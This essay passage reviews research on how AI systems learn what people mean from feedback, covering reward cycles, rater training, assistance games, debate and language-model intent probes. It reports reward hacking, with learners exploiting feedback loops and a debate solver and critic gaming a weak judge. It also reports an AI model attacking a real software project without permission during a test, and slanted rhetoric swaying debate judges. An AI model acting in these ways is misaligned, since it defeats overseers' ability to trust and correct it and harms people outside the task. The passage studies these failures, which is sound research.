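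Their method relies on a pattern called a positive reward cycle. Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a garden path into the house, and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that takes the biscuits as signs will learn the route, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will walk back and forth along the path and never go in. An owner who thought of her biscuits as incentives would avoid rewarding such loops.

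In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by cartoon dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. 36 of them gave feedback that would let a dog collect net reward by going round in at least one loop. In a later experiment, people trained a dog that seemed to learn from their feedback but in fact followed a script. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, but still rewarded steps along the path after it had done the whole task perfectly for seven days in a row. By then, the net reward for the longest loop was no longer significantly greater than zero.

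Three further experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that actually learned. Some programs maximised the feedback, and others treated it as evidence about which actions were correct. People could teach the whole task to the programs that treated feedback as evidence. The programs that maximised it learned to stay on the path but often failed to go inside, because they kept collecting rewards instead. People did not respond by making those rewards smaller, and in one experiment they gave larger ones to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon child.

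The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people generally were at training it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes users will adapt to a reinforcement learner on their own. The participants had only ten short training days to notice what was going wrong, so Ho and colleagues have not shown that people can't learn to give rewards as incentives, but someone would probably have to teach them. The alternative is to build machines that treat praise as a signal rather than an incentive, which is how people seem to mean it. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues likewise found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided that it communicates a message.

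### Training people to compare

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of Shah's proposal in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They kept the machine's assumption fixed and tried to get people to match it.

Participants compared pairs of short routes in a delivery game. Each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. The usual assumption in RLHF is that people prefer the route with the higher sum of rewards. They could also reasonably prefer the route with less regret, whose moves fall less far short of the best available ones. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal may have a higher sum than one that heads straight for the goal but has not yet arrived, even though it has more regret.

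Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions: displaying each route's sum or regret next to it, training people to calculate one or the other, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To favour sums, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to favour regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the machine learn a better reward? |
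|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number is a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training is more practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not carry the skill over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these participants were tired, and they did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, so training had less room to improve on them.

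Changing the question is easy, but its effect is hard to control. In a version of the game with random teleporting, a question meant to move people towards a third model, based on expected outcomes, moved them significantly only towards the regret model.

I consider these results promising but not settled. The groups were small, and the significance tests count each answer separately, although answers from the same person are likely to be similar. The last column comes from comparing graphs by eye. The game also has many steps, whereas most RLHF for language models compares single responses, where the difference between sums and regret largely disappears. The method should matter more for training models on long tasks.

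Such training might change people's preferences as well as how they express them. In the experiment, everyone had learned the same reward function beforehand, so the researchers could check the answers against it, but nobody can do this with people's real values. An overseer who has learned to give answers that fit the algorithm's model very well may have stopped reporting something she cares about.

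Raters may also try to teach the system without being asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which raters changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A developer who assumes that raters report what they like would misinterpret those answers.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. In it, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both earn a point for every correct change to the blocks and lose one for every wrong change.

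*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and others, shows that if we take how the person behaves as given, finding the best assistant becomes a planning problem for a single agent. The person is then part of the assistant's surroundings, and her goal is a hidden fact about those surroundings.

Even so, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

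Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and saved about four actions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the first assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

They then had real people build the same house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, the imitator's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If the assistant had made a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

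None of these players had to learn a special way of giving feedback, because the assistant had trained with a model of how people build. Models that only maximised reward predicted real people badly and worked too fast. Models that copied recordings of five people predicted them well but finished less of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants by combining the copied behaviour with planning. In half of the recordings the player had a human helper, so the model could learn how people act when someone is helping them, including any teaching they do, without a theory of how they ought to teach.

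## Learning the interpretation from people

Shah's third answer is that a machine can learn what people mean by imitating them. People constantly work out what others want, often from hints, so a machine that imitates people well enough should do it too. The best Minecraft assistants learned how people build partly through imitation.

Suppose a tenant writes to a housing office that the kitchen tap is dripping. The tenant doesn't ask for anything, but the clerk books a plumber. A machine that accurately imitates clerks will also book one, even though no designer told it to treat such a complaint as a repair request.

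### Amplification and debate

Shah thought an AI system would learn human meanings in this way under two proposed training methods. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of an AI system. Developers train the system to give the answer the person and the copies reached together. The improved system then helps the person with harder questions. Throughout, the system learns from someone who interprets questions and answers as people do.

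*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which appeared less than four weeks after Shah's post, describes debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge needs to follow the argument but doesn't need to know about passports beforehand. Nobody gives the debaters a formula for what she means by a good holiday, so to win they have to learn which reasons she finds convincing.

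Shah's inference works better for the arguments than for the verdict. The training algorithm again reads the reward literally: it receives the verdict as a number, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and pushes the debaters towards whatever earns a 1. If the judge chose Bali because its advocate was funnier, training will produce funnier debaters. Shah recognised that debate depends on what judges reward, and gave this as a reason to train the judges. The objection applies less to amplification when the system only imitates, because then there is no verdict to win.

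A system that imitates people also copies their misunderstandings, so a perfect imitator of clerks will misread the letters that clerks misread. It might do better if it also learns from what happens next, since tenants write back to complain when they are misunderstood. But some misunderstandings are never discovered. For example, a patient who plays down her pain may never find out that the doctor believed her.

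### What language models pick up

Large language models are close to the imitator Shah imagined. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then train them on feedback. If Shah was right, the first stage should already teach them a lot about what people mean.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found evidence that it does. Kwon wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. In half of them, the person is proud of it and wants recognition, and in the other half, the person wants blunt criticism. The two messages about each object end with the same words, so only the opening shows what the person wants.

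Kwon recorded each model's internal activity just before it would reply and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify from this activity which kind of message the model had received. On phrasings not used in training, the probe was 100% accurate for all six models, which came from four families. A classifier given only the words of the message did no better than chance. The probe was also 99% accurate on versions of two models that had been through only the first stage of training.

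In a harder test, the person mentioned either that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going into their portfolio, but never said what they wanted. The probe still distinguished the two wishes 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that used only the words.

The replies were less reliable. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it offered no unsolicited feedback. She checked for this automatically with a word list, whose results matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of the replies they checked. Kwon then tried to improve the replies by adding a pattern of activity derived from the probe to one layer of each model as it generated the reply.

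| Model | Normal replies that honoured the wish | With the added activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe could detect the person's wish perfectly in the first three models, but their responses often didn't follow it. For Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about what the person wanted worked about as well as the added activity, at 93%. But when Kwon only told the model to "consider what this person is looking for", the figure fell from 65% to 45%. In the two smaller Qwen models, the added activity also removed most of the feedback that other people had asked for.

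A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that it understands the person. The failure is also mild, since even a kind reader might offer the maker of a birdhouse a tip, as Kwon acknowledges. Still, the results separate knowing what someone means from acting on it. Later training may have taught these models to offer help at every opportunity, overriding what they had learned from human writing. Kwon's experiments can't settle this because they measure replies only from models that had been through both stages of training.

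In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker implies rather than states. They wrote 30 messages that each implied a question, implied a request for guidance, or mainly expressed a feeling. "I don't know how to start this assignment", for example, implies a request for guidance. They asked 51 people and five language models to sort the messages into these three groups.

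GPT-4o agreed with the most common human reading on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 on 15. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, which is what random guessing would average. People also disagreed, so for the most ambiguous messages there is no single human interpretation for a machine to learn. On a typical message, about 72% of people chose the most common reading, but on the most ambiguous one only 43% did.

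Hota and Jokinen then told models the kind of intent behind each message. A new group of 84 people rated the resulting replies as more relevant and of higher quality than replies written without this hint. As with Kwon's explicit instruction, models could use an intention when it was stated, but in ordinary conversation they usually have to infer it. All the models in Kwon's main comparison and in the sorting test date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems probably do better. Outsiders can't run Kwon's probe on the strongest current systems because the developers don't release the internal activity it needs.

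In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a far more serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without permission during a cybersecurity test. When asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful, so better interpretation of human feedback alone would not have prevented it.

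### The Model Spec

Developers can also tell a language model in ordinary words how to interpret people. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec asks models to serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection on context explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

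Like inverse reward design, the Spec treats what a person wrote as evidence of what they want. Inverse reward design needs a formula for this because its robot doesn't understand language. The Spec can use the word "ordinarily" and rely on the model to recognise the exceptions. Suppose a user asks for help deleting duplicate photos, and half the duplicates are in a folder called "backup". Her instruction covers those copies, but she probably wants to keep them. A designer working with formulas would have had to anticipate backups, but a model trained on human writing already has information about what they are for.

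A rule this loose is hard to teach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. So even if a system can read the rule, OpenAI still has to train it to follow the rule.

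### Can people judge well enough?

In a debate, the debaters aim to meet the judge's standards. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier. A biased judge could reach better verdicts than she would alone if she changes her mind when a debater points out the bias, but if she welcomes arguments that support her bias, she would train the debaters to supply them. Debate might therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it, though the article presents this threshold only as an intuition.

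In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their five experiments with human judges had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one. In the basic version, the judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

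The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned statement, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but about half of it only brought the judges up to the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better than individual judges. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

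Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Human judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that slanted rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

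Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so neither shows what debaters would learn from imperfect judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, did this training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A language model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training. When they trained the solver only to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell.

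Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain real mistakes. The experiment used no human judges, but it supports Shah's warning that debaters learn whatever the judge rewards.

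### Helping human judges

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how AI can help people judge better. Shah gave the project guidance. Raters judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with high-quality labels for 1,918 sentences. An AI rater was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the AI.

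| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The kind of help made a large difference. When raters saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, they relied on it too much and did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Search results and quotations without the AI's conclusions helped when its verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing raters a short debate between two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. The AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and the arguments were long enough that raters may have ignored them.

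Some of the final two-point gain may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. Practice clearly mattered in a further round with the same pool of raters, where unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the evidence no longer gave these raters a significant benefit, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Training judges, as Shah proposed, can therefore make tools that once helped them useless or harmful, so developers would need to keep testing those tools as the judges improve.
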